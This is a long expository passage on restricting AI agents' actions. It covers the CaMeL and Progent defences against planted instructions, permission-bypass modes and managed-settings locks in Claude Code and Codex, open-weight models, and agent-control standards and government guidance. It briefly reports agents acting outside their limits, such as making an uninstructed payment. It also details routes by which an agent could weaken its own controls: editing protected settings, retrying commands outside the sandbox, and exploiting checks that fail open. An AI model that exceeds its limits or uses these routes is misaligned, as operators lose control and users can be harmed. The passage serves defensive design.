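The protection reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this reduction on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The extension across agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest. Better models seem to write better programs, so the reduction may continue to shrink.

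Most failures arose because the planning model has to write the program before it has any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds an unexpected result, while CaMeL can only follow branches that the program already contains. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format, which operators have to write in advance.

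In an outside evaluation, Ma and colleagues reached a similar verdict. CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also prevented more harmless tasks from being completed than any other defence. They didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, because it would have needed extensive new policies. In earlier tests on AgentDyn, no attacks against CaMeL succeeded, but no tasks were completed either, which is the same result as blocking every action.

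Some requests don't fit the design. If the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the steps are in the email, and the planning model can't plan them because it isn't allowed to read the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes this as a fundamental limit of separating planning from data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of such defences, shows that CaMeL's labels can also miss a value's dependence on a branch that doesn't run. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, `urgent` stays "no" and isn't labelled as depending on the email, although it does. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that their extension has the same fault.

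### Permissions for one task: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop but replaces the standing list, which has to allow whatever any task might need, with one that a language model writes for each task. The new list consists of rules on tool names and arguments, and a gate refuses every call that no rule allows. If the user asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the list permits only reading mail, so the assistant can't send the accountant a false message, even though the accountant is an approved recipient. If the user asks for a reply to the accountant, the list has to permit an email to the accountant, and the gate can let the false message through.

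Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the figures were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules written by people eliminated these failures.

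The Progent paper left out two AgentDojo attacks in which the attacker persuades the agent to recommend one legitimate hotel over another. Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task requires, so the exclusion is consistent with its scope, but the 1.0% figure doesn't cover such attacks.

Later tests of Progent had mixed results. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o mini, 7.7% of the rewritten attacks on AgentDojo got past Progent, while 28.0% got past PIGuard, and Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, where the tasks are more open-ended, two models completed fewer than 7% of harmless tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence.

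### Who writes the policy

The model that writes Progent's rules sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions at the start of a task. It may later revise the rules based on what the tools return, which can contain planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this and warns that an update could loosen the restrictions by accident. An attacker who can influence the rules could also get them to allow an action they would otherwise block.

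One defence is to fix the agent's policy before it reads anything untrusted, so that planted text can't influence the rules. When Shi and colleagues tried this, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%. But the rules may be too broad, because the model has to write them without information such as which of several contacts the task concerns. They can also be too narrow when the user's request refers the agent to an email for the details. Ma and colleagues count only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used as leaving the action open in this way, compared with 12 of 60 in AgentDyn, so AgentDojo probably understates the drawbacks of a fixed policy.

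Progent's current version has a second reply, which is to allow updates but treat them differently according to their direction. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver checks whether a proposed policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Progent automatically adopts a new policy if it permits nothing that the old one refused. Any other update would add a permission, so it needs approval. Planted text that fools the model writing the rules therefore gains the attacker no new permission unless it also fools whoever approves the update. It could still lead the model to remove a permission the user needs, which would stop the task.

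Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests added permissions, so a person wouldn't face many requests. But each request is hard to judge, because a genuine to-do list and a planted instruction both reach the agent as tool output, and the person has to work out which one prompted the request. No attack succeeded when careful reviewers checked both the first policy and the requests. However, those reviewers were assumed to have strong security awareness, which ordinary users may lack.

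The headline figure of 1.0% comes from a different setting, in which Progent approved every update automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. Because every update was approved, the solver's check prevented nothing in those runs, so the low rate depended on the model writing sensible rules even after reading planted text. When they added text aimed at the updates, the success rate rose only slightly. That is encouraging evidence about GPT-4o and those particular attacks, but not a guarantee. Automatically refusing every added permission gave a lower attack success rate than approving them all, and is the safer setting for an agent that works unattended.

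People can also write rules that no model may change. Progent checks these standing rules first, and a rule written for one task can't allow what a standing rule forbids. The list of approved recipients should be a standing rule. Progent can't enforce the daily cap in P2 this way because its rules keep no running total.

There is little official guidance on choosing between these designs. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute NIST names planted instructions as a risk and least privilege as a measure organisations already use. It also asks developers and researchers which controls work and how mature they are.

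None of the designs solves the problem of false messages when the task itself requires sending a message. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell the accountant what the plumber's invoice says, and the invoice is false. CaMeL's program is correct, Progent's permission is necessary, and the accountant is an approved recipient, so the false information is sent. An operator could use CaMeL's labels to hold any email containing an outsider's content until the user has read it, but passing on such content is a large part of an email assistant's job, so the user would have many emails to review.

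## Operators who remove restrictions, and agents that find gaps in them

A restriction binds only those who can't change the system that enforces it. An attacker who plants text in an email can influence what the model proposes but can't delete the daily cap on transfers, while the operator can. A cap in the harness binds an employee who can't edit the harness, but not the company that installed it. A cap at the bank also binds the company's software, until the account holder asks the bank to raise it.

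### Who can remove what

The table below assumes that a company (the operator) rents a model from its developer and gives the email assistant to employees (the users) who aren't administrators of their own computers. It leaves out software flaws, which could give any of these parties more power.

| Place of enforcement | Outsider | User | Operator | Model developer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
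| Prompt | No, but planted text can counteract it | No, but can argue against it | Yes | No | No, but can ignore it |
| Harness | No | Only settings left unlocked | Yes | Only if it also makes the harness | Only if its tools can change the settings |
| Operating system and network | No | Only with administrator rights | Yes | No | Only if it runs with administrator rights |
| Model provider's service | No | No | No, but can switch to another model | Yes, if it runs the service | No |
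| Credential issuer | No | Only by approving a broader credential | Only if it runs the issuer | No | No, but can request a broader credential |
| Receiving service | No | Only if the account is the user's | Only if the account is the operator's | No | No |

The operator is authorised to remove any restriction in the first three rows, and the model's developer controls its own service. The issuer and the bank have authority over the last two rows, although an account holder can usually ask for a change. The agent isn't authorised to remove any restriction, so its column describes only what it might be able to do.

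One person can also have several of these roles. A programmer who runs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both user and operator, and can remove all the restrictions in the first three rows.

### Modes that skip approval

Removing a restriction is often legitimate, and the makers of coding agents document how to do it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes `bypassPermissions`, a Claude Code mode that skips nearly all permission prompts and most safety checks but still enforces rules that block an action. OpenAI documents a Codex mode with no sandbox or approvals and labels it "not recommended".

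These modes exist partly because people tire of prompts, and partly because an unattended job has nobody to answer them. A restriction can also be redundant or unworkable in some environments. For example, Codex's sandbox may not start inside a container whose configuration blocks the system functions the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex inside it without its own sandbox. The container still limits Codex, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could send out anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted projects.

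Codex has separate settings for when it asks for approval and for what its commands can reach, so a user who only wants fewer interruptions can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox. Huang and Zhou argue that the sandbox makes such a fully automatic mode acceptable because it limits the possible damage.

Claude Code has several precautions against entering `bypassPermissions` mode carelessly. The user has to enable it when starting the program and accept a warning that they are responsible for what the agent does without checks. Claude Code saves this acceptance, so later sessions skip the warning. On Linux and macOS, it won't start in this mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. A project's settings file can't turn the mode on, because otherwise somebody could publish a project that removed the restrictions of everyone who opened it.

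The `bypassPermissions` mode can also weaken plan mode, in which Claude Code normally blocks edits while the agent drafts a plan. In an interactive terminal session where `bypassPermissions` is available, Claude Code stops enforcing that block. The model still receives an instruction not to edit, but if it proposes an edit anyway, the edit generally runs without a permission prompt.

### Locks against users

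A company may not want each employee to decide whether to use such a mode. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how an administrator can install settings that override those of users and projects. One setting disables `bypassPermissions`, and another makes Claude Code ignore every permission rule except the company's. Anthropic notes that the block on `bypassPermissions` works from any settings file, but a user could delete it from a personal one.

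OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session and which Codex restores at the next start. If an administrator turns on the sandbox only as a default, employees can still turn it off. Command rules in the requirements can forbid a command or require approval for it, but can't permit one. When several rules match, the strictest applies, so a user's own rules can tighten the company's policy but not loosen it. OpenAI applies such requirements to its own use of Codex.

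These locks have limits. An employee with administrator rights on the computer can edit the company's settings, so some companies use device management software to reinstall them regularly. The settings also apply to only one product, and Anthropic points out that they don't cover a developer who reaches the model through another tool. Even within one product, a lock may not block every way of doing what it forbids. OpenAI says that on Windows, a managed rule against reading certain files applies to Codex's file tools but not to its shell commands.

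An administrator can also remove a restriction by accident. Suppose a company installs a file on every laptop that forbids Claude Code from reading the payroll folder, and somebody later adds an unrelated setting in Anthropic's web console. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source of company settings. The console ranks above the file, so Claude Code ignores nearly everything in the file, including the payroll rule. It displays no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can configure Claude Code to combine the sources instead.

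### Models that anyone can run

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Whoever runs the model chooses the prompt, the harness and the operating system, and doesn't need a provider's service. That person therefore controls everything in the first four rows of the table. If the developer offered the model in a restricted harness, the published weights don't include those restrictions.

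Open-weight models keep any training to refuse harmful requests when someone downloads them, but that training only makes a model less likely to propose an action. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

How much this matters depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones, which are available only through a provider's service. The latest overall figure on *Open-weight models*, a page of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, is from May 2026. Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

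The gap seems somewhat larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at 6–7 months in October 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in its earlier internal evaluations. However, public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that they did so by almost a factor of two compared with private benchmarks. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's overall figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. But private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them in a degraded form.

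By any of these estimates, restricting a capability at the provider's service delays its unrestricted use by only months. There is no delay for tasks that older models already do well, such as sending emails and making transfers.

Developers could preserve the provider's control by not publishing weights, but that would also take the models away from defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both claims can be true, since a defensive tool protects only organisations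 with the staff to install it.

### Restrictions that survive a change of model

The bank's cap applies to a payment whatever model or harness requested it. If an issuer doesn't grant a token for the user's mailbox, an open model has no more access to that mailbox than a closed one. The person who runs the model can't remove either restriction because they can't change the bank's or the issuer's software.

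Restrictions enforced by outside parties, such as banks and token issuers, cover only actions that need those parties' cooperation. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can do that preparation on a private machine and would face outside restrictions only when trying to use the attack.

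These restrictions also burden legitimate users. The bank often can't tell whether a payment comes from a person, a well-restricted assistant or an agent with no restrictions, so it has to apply the same limits to everyone. Few payments come from agents acting without authority, so even a fairly accurate check would mostly delay legitimate ones. A cap may stop somebody from paying a $6,000 roofing bill even when no agent is involved.

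The bank could reserve higher limits for requests with attestation that a known harness is running. People with approved software would then face fewer delays, but someone who carefully wrote their own harness would not. The bank would also have to decide whose software to approve.

### Punishing removal

A government could try to deter people from disabling action restrictions on agents by making it an offence. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is a precedent. It prohibits people from circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, with exemptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years.

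Such a law would cover a lot of harmless conduct. It would apply to someone who follows OpenAI's advice and turns off the Codex sandbox inside a properly isolated container, and to a researcher who disables a restriction to study how a model behaves without it. Exemptions could protect both, but every new arrangement might need another exemption.

A law against removing restrictions would also miss much of the conduct it was meant for. A person who downloads open weights and writes a new harness has removed nothing, because the harness never contained a restriction. To cover that person, the law would have to require restrictions. Enforcement would be difficult too, because the change happens on a private computer. And somebody who plans to steal money with an agent already risks punishment for theft.

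A narrower rule would be easier to justify, such as one that penalises operators who tell customers a restriction is in force and then switch it off. The rule would enforce a specific promise, and an auditor could check the operator's logs against it. This wouldn't stop criminals, but it would give honest operators a reason not to quietly remove a restriction when it becomes inconvenient.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

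In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents had acted outside their intended limits. They included OpenAI, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Anthropic, whose disclosure the Anadolu Agency reported in July. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will respect a limit just because there is no attacker. The limit has to hold even if the agent proposes an action that would weaken it.

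To stop the agent from editing its own rules, Claude Code has a list of protected files and folders. The list includes the folder with Claude Code's settings, the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal, and the stored copy of the company's policy. A permission rule in the settings can't approve changes to these files in advance, so in auto mode the classifier still reviews them. However, `bypassPermissions` allows the changes immediately, so a user who turns off the prompts to save time also lets the agent edit the rules for later sessions.

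For this reason, where the rules are stored matters more than a warning about editing them. If an agent changes the stored copy of the company's policy, the change lasts only until Claude Code next fetches the original from Anthropic's servers. A file that only an administrator can write to is safer still, provided the agent doesn't run as an administrator. In Brooker's design, the policy is stored in a gateway on another machine, so the agent has no file to edit.

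Some settings deserve protection even though they don't forbid any action. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a configuration file inside a project can't change the model provider, the login settings or the destination of Codex's activity records. An agent couldn't redirect those records by editing that file, so the company would still receive them.

An agent could also loosen its limits without editing a settings file. Claude Code's classifier therefore blocks the agent by default from typing into Claude Code's own interface, which counts as changing its own permissions, and from starting a second agent that has no approvals or sandbox. These checks are useful, but the classifier can miss such actions. A separate user account or a restricted credential is more dependable where it can achieve the same result.

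### When a check cannot run

If a restriction stops applying when something breaks, an agent can get past it without looking for a gap. Both Claude Code and Codex can have this problem with company settings that they fetch over the internet. OpenAI states that Codex continues without those requirements if it can't reach the service and has no valid stored copy. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* describes similar default behaviour on a computer that has never fetched the settings, although Claude Code still applies any company settings installed on the device. Even when the connection works, a session can sometimes start a moment before the settings arrive.

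An administrator can set Claude Code to exit if it can't fetch the current settings, but then affected users can't start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. Installing the settings on each device avoids this dependence, and Anthropic says it provides stronger guarantees because the operating system can protect the file. Settings installed this way don't apply to sessions on Anthropic's cloud machines, so a company that runs Claude Code both there and on its own devices needs both methods.

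Mistakes in the settings cause the same dilemma on a smaller scale. If a company's list of permitted tool servers is wholly invalid, Claude Code treats it as empty and admits none, so the list fails closed. A wholly invalid list of forbidden servers fails open. Claude Code drops it with a warning, because blocking every server would go far beyond what the company had written. A rule about the minimum version of the program also fails open, so that a typing error can't stop every employee from working.

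Failing closed is usually easier to accept for decisions about single actions, because the work can continue in another way. Codex doesn't run an action if its automatic reviewer crashes, returns an unreadable answer or takes too long. Claude Code likewise denies an action if Anthropic's server was supposed to review it but returned no verdict.

Operators also need to decide what happens after repeated refusals. Claude Code's auto mode pauses and asks the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. In an unattended run, the action stays blocked, but the agent keeps working and can try something else. Each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss something it should block, so it is safer to end an unattended run after a few refusals.

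### Limits that fail separately

Operators can reduce the effect of a gap in one limit by adding more limits. If a gate misses 5% of forbidden actions and a sandbox independently misses 5%, both miss 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). The second limit adds no protection against a mistake that disables both.

In Claude Code's default settings, the sandbox depends partly on the permission prompts. When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can retry it outside, subject to approval. This is reasonable while a person answers the prompts, but in `bypassPermissions` mode Claude Code can approve the retry without asking. Removing the prompts therefore also gives the agent a way out of the sandbox. Operators who count the prompts and the sandbox as two separate protections need the stricter sandbox setting that turns the retry off.

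A single failure is less likely to disable several limits if different software enforces them and different people control them. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits on processes, files, network access, the rate of requests to outside services and, finally, spending. A mistake in the email assistant's harness might let a script run freely, but it wouldn't raise the bank's spending cap. A company could also give control of that cap to its finance department rather than the assistant's developers.

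Gaps may still remain despite these measures. According to the National Law Review, US agencies advised developers in October 2026 to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how much damage a single failure may do and who can stop it. The control for revoking the assistant's bank credential should be on a machine the assistant can't reach, because a stop button inside a compromised harness may not work. A narrow credential, such as the one for a single plumber, limits the damage from any unnoticed gap.

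## Agreeing on which restrictions to standardise

Operators currently choose their own restrictions and write them in whatever form their software accepts. A bank that deals with fifty companies' payment agents can't assume that any two have the same limits, and a company that moves its agents to another product has to rewrite its rules. A common standard could help with both problems, but people who ask for one may mean quite different things. A standard could fix:

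- the format of a policy, so that every gate can read the same file
- the points at which the harness checks the policy, such as just before each tool call
- the actions that the policy restricts
- the evidence that shows a restriction is in force

For P2, the daily cap on transfers, a shared format would let an operator carry the rule from one product to another. A shared checkpoint would make every harness check the rule before it runs `transfer`. Neither would require a payment agent to have a cap. A standard for the restricted actions could require one, but somebody would have to decide whether the cap should be $500. A standard for evidence would let the bank ask every company for the same log or audit report, but an auditor can't test compliance with a restriction that nobody has defined.

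Companies can agree more easily on a format for describing restrictions than on which actions to restrict. Two companies can use the same format and still forbid completely different actions, so neither gives up much by adopting it. A shared list of forbidden actions, however, would change what their agents can do for customers.

### Why a common list is hard to write

The same call can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, commented on an AI assistant that had reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. Booking systems remove people from waiting lists all the time, usually at their own request. A standard that forbade the call would prevent the harm but also block these ordinary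 removals. The gym could solve the problem more easily than any standard could, by letting each customer's credential remove only that customer's name.

Tools also lack common names. The payment tool is `transfer` in Ray's example and `send_money` in ToolFence's, so a rule written for one name would miss the other. A standard could refer to effects instead, such as "moves money", but then someone would have to label every tool correctly. A command-line tool would need nearly every label.

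Sectors also tolerate different levels of risk. Princeton researchers argued in comments to NIST that critical infrastructure needs a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which allows between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000 (summarised in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). A shop could probably accept wrong refunds far more often than that. Even the $500 cap would be far too low for a company's treasury department and too high for a teenager's account.

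### A shared format: the Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, from June 2026, deals with format and checkpoints. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent loop, and each framework has its own place for checks. A company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, and its security team can't review the rules in one place. Under the specification, the company writes one manifest, a settings file listing which policy to consult, at which point, and about which part of the action.

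The manifest can attach a policy to any of eight points:

| Point | What the policy can check |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | The configuration and environment, before the agent starts |
| `input` | The user's message, before the model reads it |
| `pre_model_call` | Everything about to go to the model |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the software acts on it |
| `pre_tool_call` | The tool's name and arguments, before the tool runs |
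| `post_tool_call` | The tool's result, before it enters the context |
| `output` | The final answer, before it leaves the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | Conditions at the end of the session, for logs and audits |

At each point, the policy returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. The harness, which the specification calls the host, applies the verdict and can redact part of a text. To enforce P1, the rule about personal data, an operator could add a check at `post_tool_call` to remove a diagnosis from a document before the model reads it, and another at `pre_tool_call` to examine the finished email.

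Microsoft's example of an email agent uses only `pre_tool_call`:

1. The manifest names one policy and attaches it to `pre_tool_call`. It also states where to find the tool's name and arguments, and gives `send_email` a clearance of "internal".
2. The model proposes an email to an address outside the company.
3. The host passes the tool's name and arguments to the specification's software, which arranges them in a standard form.
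4. The policy reads the recipient's address and returns "deny".
5. The host refuses the call.

A Python program and a JavaScript program can load this manifest unchanged and get the same verdict. Microsoft also tests that its .NET and Rust versions return identical verdicts for identical inputs. This consistency is useful to a company that moves an agent between languages, because a list of entries can change meaning when it is moved, as the list copied from Claude Code to Docker's software did. However, the Python and JavaScript versions load the same core program, so their agreement is unsurprising. A harder test would be for another company to write its own core from the specification alone and compare the verdicts. The example uses version 0.3.1-beta, so the format may still change.

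### One manifest, different facts

The specification's software keeps no memory between checks, so for each check the host must pass in a snapshot of any session information the policy depends on, such as earlier tool calls or approvals. Two hosts can therefore expect the same verdict only if they supply the same information.

Suppose two companies use the same manifest for P2. One company's host counts payments that the bank hasn't confirmed yet, as the LeanGuard gate does, and the other's counts only completed payments. The first host can then refuse a transfer that the second would allow, although both follow the specification.

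Microsoft's tests can't reveal this difference because they give every version the same snapshot. To remove the difference, a standard would have to define what "spent today" includes and which time zone it uses. The email example needs a similar definition, since a contractor with a company address could count as internal or external. Each definition decides a small part of what a restriction covers, so a format can't stay entirely neutral about content if its users want the same results.

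The specification lets a host attach a classifier's result to the facts, so a policy for P1 could compare a judge's score with a threshold. Two operators with different judges would then also get different verdicts on the same email from the same manifest. They might handle "escalate" differently too, with one asking the finance department and the other the employee who started the task.

Microsoft lets users of the Agent Control Specification decide which actions to forbid. The example blocks outside recipients because its policy includes that rule. A policy that allowed every call would also fit the format, so a company could truthfully tell customers that it uses the specification even if its policy restricts nothing.

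### Cedar, Rego and tool annotations

The rule in the email example is in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that many companies already use to control access to cloud software. Amazon's Cedar is a narrower language for the same purpose. A Cedar policy considers who is acting, which action they want to take, what it affects, and the circumstances. P2 could look like this:

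```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.spent_today + context.amount > 500 };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and one `forbid` overrides any number of permits. Its limited grammar makes it practical for a program to check, for example, whether a new policy permits anything that the old one refused. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so it cannot express "warn" or "escalate" on its own. Rego can search through much more complicated data and return any structured answer, including a reason or a request for approval. This flexibility makes Rego policies harder to analyse in advance. Ray similarly found that a policy can be checked before use only if its language is narrow enough.

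Neither language keeps the running total, so the host has to supply `spent_today`. Cedar skips a rule that it can't evaluate, so if the host omits the total, the `forbid` above has no effect and the transfer goes through as long as another rule permits it. Rego has the same problem, because a rule that refers to a missing value doesn't apply. As with FORGE, the remedy is to permit the transfer only if the total is known and within the cap.

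Microsoft points out that Cedar and Rego also don't model an agent loop. They evaluate a request when a program submits one, but they don't determine when to submit it, which facts to collect, or what to do with the result. The Agent Control Specification covers those steps and relies on a language such as Rego for the rule itself.

The Model Context Protocol's annotations describe tools instead of restricting them. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to contact outside systems. These labels give different products a small common vocabulary, and a gate could require approval before any destructive tool runs, whatever its name. But the labels are nearly as coarse as GitLab's categories and can't distinguish paying a bill from posting a comment. Under the protocol, developers should not trust the labels unless they trust the server that supplied them.

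An operator can combine these formats. An annotation can suggest how to classify a tool, a Cedar or Rego rule can state the limit, and a manifest can determine when the host consults the rule. The operator still has to supply the number 500, because none of the formats includes it.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Some official documents do propose content. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the first cyber security guidance on agents from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on the legal site Mondaq, counts more than 100 recommendations. Several of them name restrictions that an operator could build into a gate or a credential:

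- Agents may use only approved tools, in approved versions.
- Agents may not change their own privileges.
- A person approves actions where a mistake would be costly, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records.
- Requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. The rule about logs would hold back the deletion even if the company had never anticipated such a request.

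Many other recommendations state only an objective. The agencies tell operators to write explicit "do-not-do" rules but don't specify what those rules should forbid. They also want people to approve high-impact actions, but leave the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. They are clear that the agent should never make that decision.

Even the concrete recommendations need interpretation. Every email is an outgoing network connection, so taken literally, the user would have to approve each message the assistant sends. That is presumably not the intent, but the text doesn't specify which connections need approval. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant that reads private mail and pays bills. That advice is easy to follow but of little help to an operator who has already decided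 to deploy one.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature. Mayer Brown notes that their guidance has no legal force, though it may influence what regulators expect.

### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber security agency CISA published ten practices, mainly for laboratories that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the title refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

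The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the first practice, under which operators should limit an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its task requires, and use single-use infrastructure where possible. They should route network access through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway, much as in Brooker's design. They should pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring.

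The NSA and CISA also contributed to the Five Eyes guidance, which lists network access among the actions a person might approve. The October practices instead rely on a list of allowed destinations. With such a list, the email assistant could connect to the mail service and the bank without anyone's approval. The difference makes sense given the documents' audiences, because a laboratory that runs thousands of agents through long tasks can't have a person approve each connection.

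The October practices also define a control incident, and this definition may prove more influential than their list of controls. According to the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, including implicit ones. The examples include unauthorised payments. The invoice agent that renewed a subscription without being told to could therefore have caused a control incident, if the payment was significant enough.

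"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a stranger's email tricks the assistant into sending out payroll data, that is not a control incident under this definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion. He also objects that the practices ask operators to monitor the model, harness, machine and network but not the credentials through which a deployed agent acts. His company sells security services, but this second objection is sound for deployed agents, because the bank's record of a payment is evidence the agent can't tamper with. Excluding attacks is reasonable for a laboratory that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions by itself. Operators need to record both categories, because a gate has to stop the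 payroll email whoever prompted it.

### Singapore's framework, AIUC-1 and the EU AI Act

In January 2026, Singapore's government published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is more a method for choosing restrictions than a list of them. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Under the framework, organisations should restrict an agent's tools and data and require a person's approval at certain points, such as before an irreversible action, but each organisation chooses the tools and approval points.

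AIUC-1 is a private certification standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents. It requires third-party testing and safeguards against tool calls that exceed an agent's intended scope. The certified company defines that scope, so a certificate shows that someone tested the company's limits, but not that the limits are strict. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand strict limits, although a certifier earns more if more companies pass.

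The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts that binds companies by law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking its prohibitions. But the prohibitions concern uses of AI, such as social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work, not actions of agents. An agent might make the same database query for a lawful credit check and for an unlawful social score. A gate that receives the query can't determine its purpose, so enforcing the prohibition would need a judge, as P1 does.

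Of the Act's prohibitions, the one on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases comes closest to banning a specific action, but it still depends on what the images are for. An agent that empties its user's bank account doesn't break any of the prohibitions merely by making the transfers. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which apply later than the prohibitions, require that people can oversee and stop a system. They state this as an objective and don't list which tool calls to block.

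| Document | Concrete restrictions | What the operator still decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Approved tools only; no change to an agent's own privileges; review before logs are deleted | Which tools to approve; which actions have a high impact | Nobody |
| October 2026 practices | Network allowlist through a monitored gateway; no interference with monitors or logs | Which tools and destinations a task requires | Nobody |
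| Singapore's framework | Few; limits on tools and approval points in general terms | The limits and the approval points | Nobody |
| AIUC-1 | Tested safeguards against out-of-scope tool calls | The scope | Companies that seek the certificate |
| EU AI Act | None for particular tool calls | How to prevent prohibited uses | Companies within the law's reach |

### What NIST's respondents agreed on

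NIST issued its request for information in January 2026, before any of the US practices appeared. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

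The news site Cybersecurity Dive reports more than 930 comments, and Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 of them as substantive. Most of those they list come from companies and trade associations, so the consensus mainly reflects the views of organisations that build, sell or use agents. Within that group, the most common request was to extend existing NIST frameworks rather than create a new one. Respondents recommended least privilege, isolation and monitoring during operation more often than any other combination of controls. Several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that at least one exact check must run outside the model.

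Respondents agree less on particular designs than on the kinds of control they want. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, wants virtual machines instead of containers, for the same reason as NVIDIA's red team. Many respondents want each agent to have a verifiable identity, but they propose different systems, and a company's proposal often resembles what it already sells. Okta would treat agents as a new type of user account, while GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, would base their identities on domain names.

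Respondents also differed on how firmly to state requirements. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, called agents' broad, long-lasting credentials "a basic architectural design failure". That view would support a rule against such credentials. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer.

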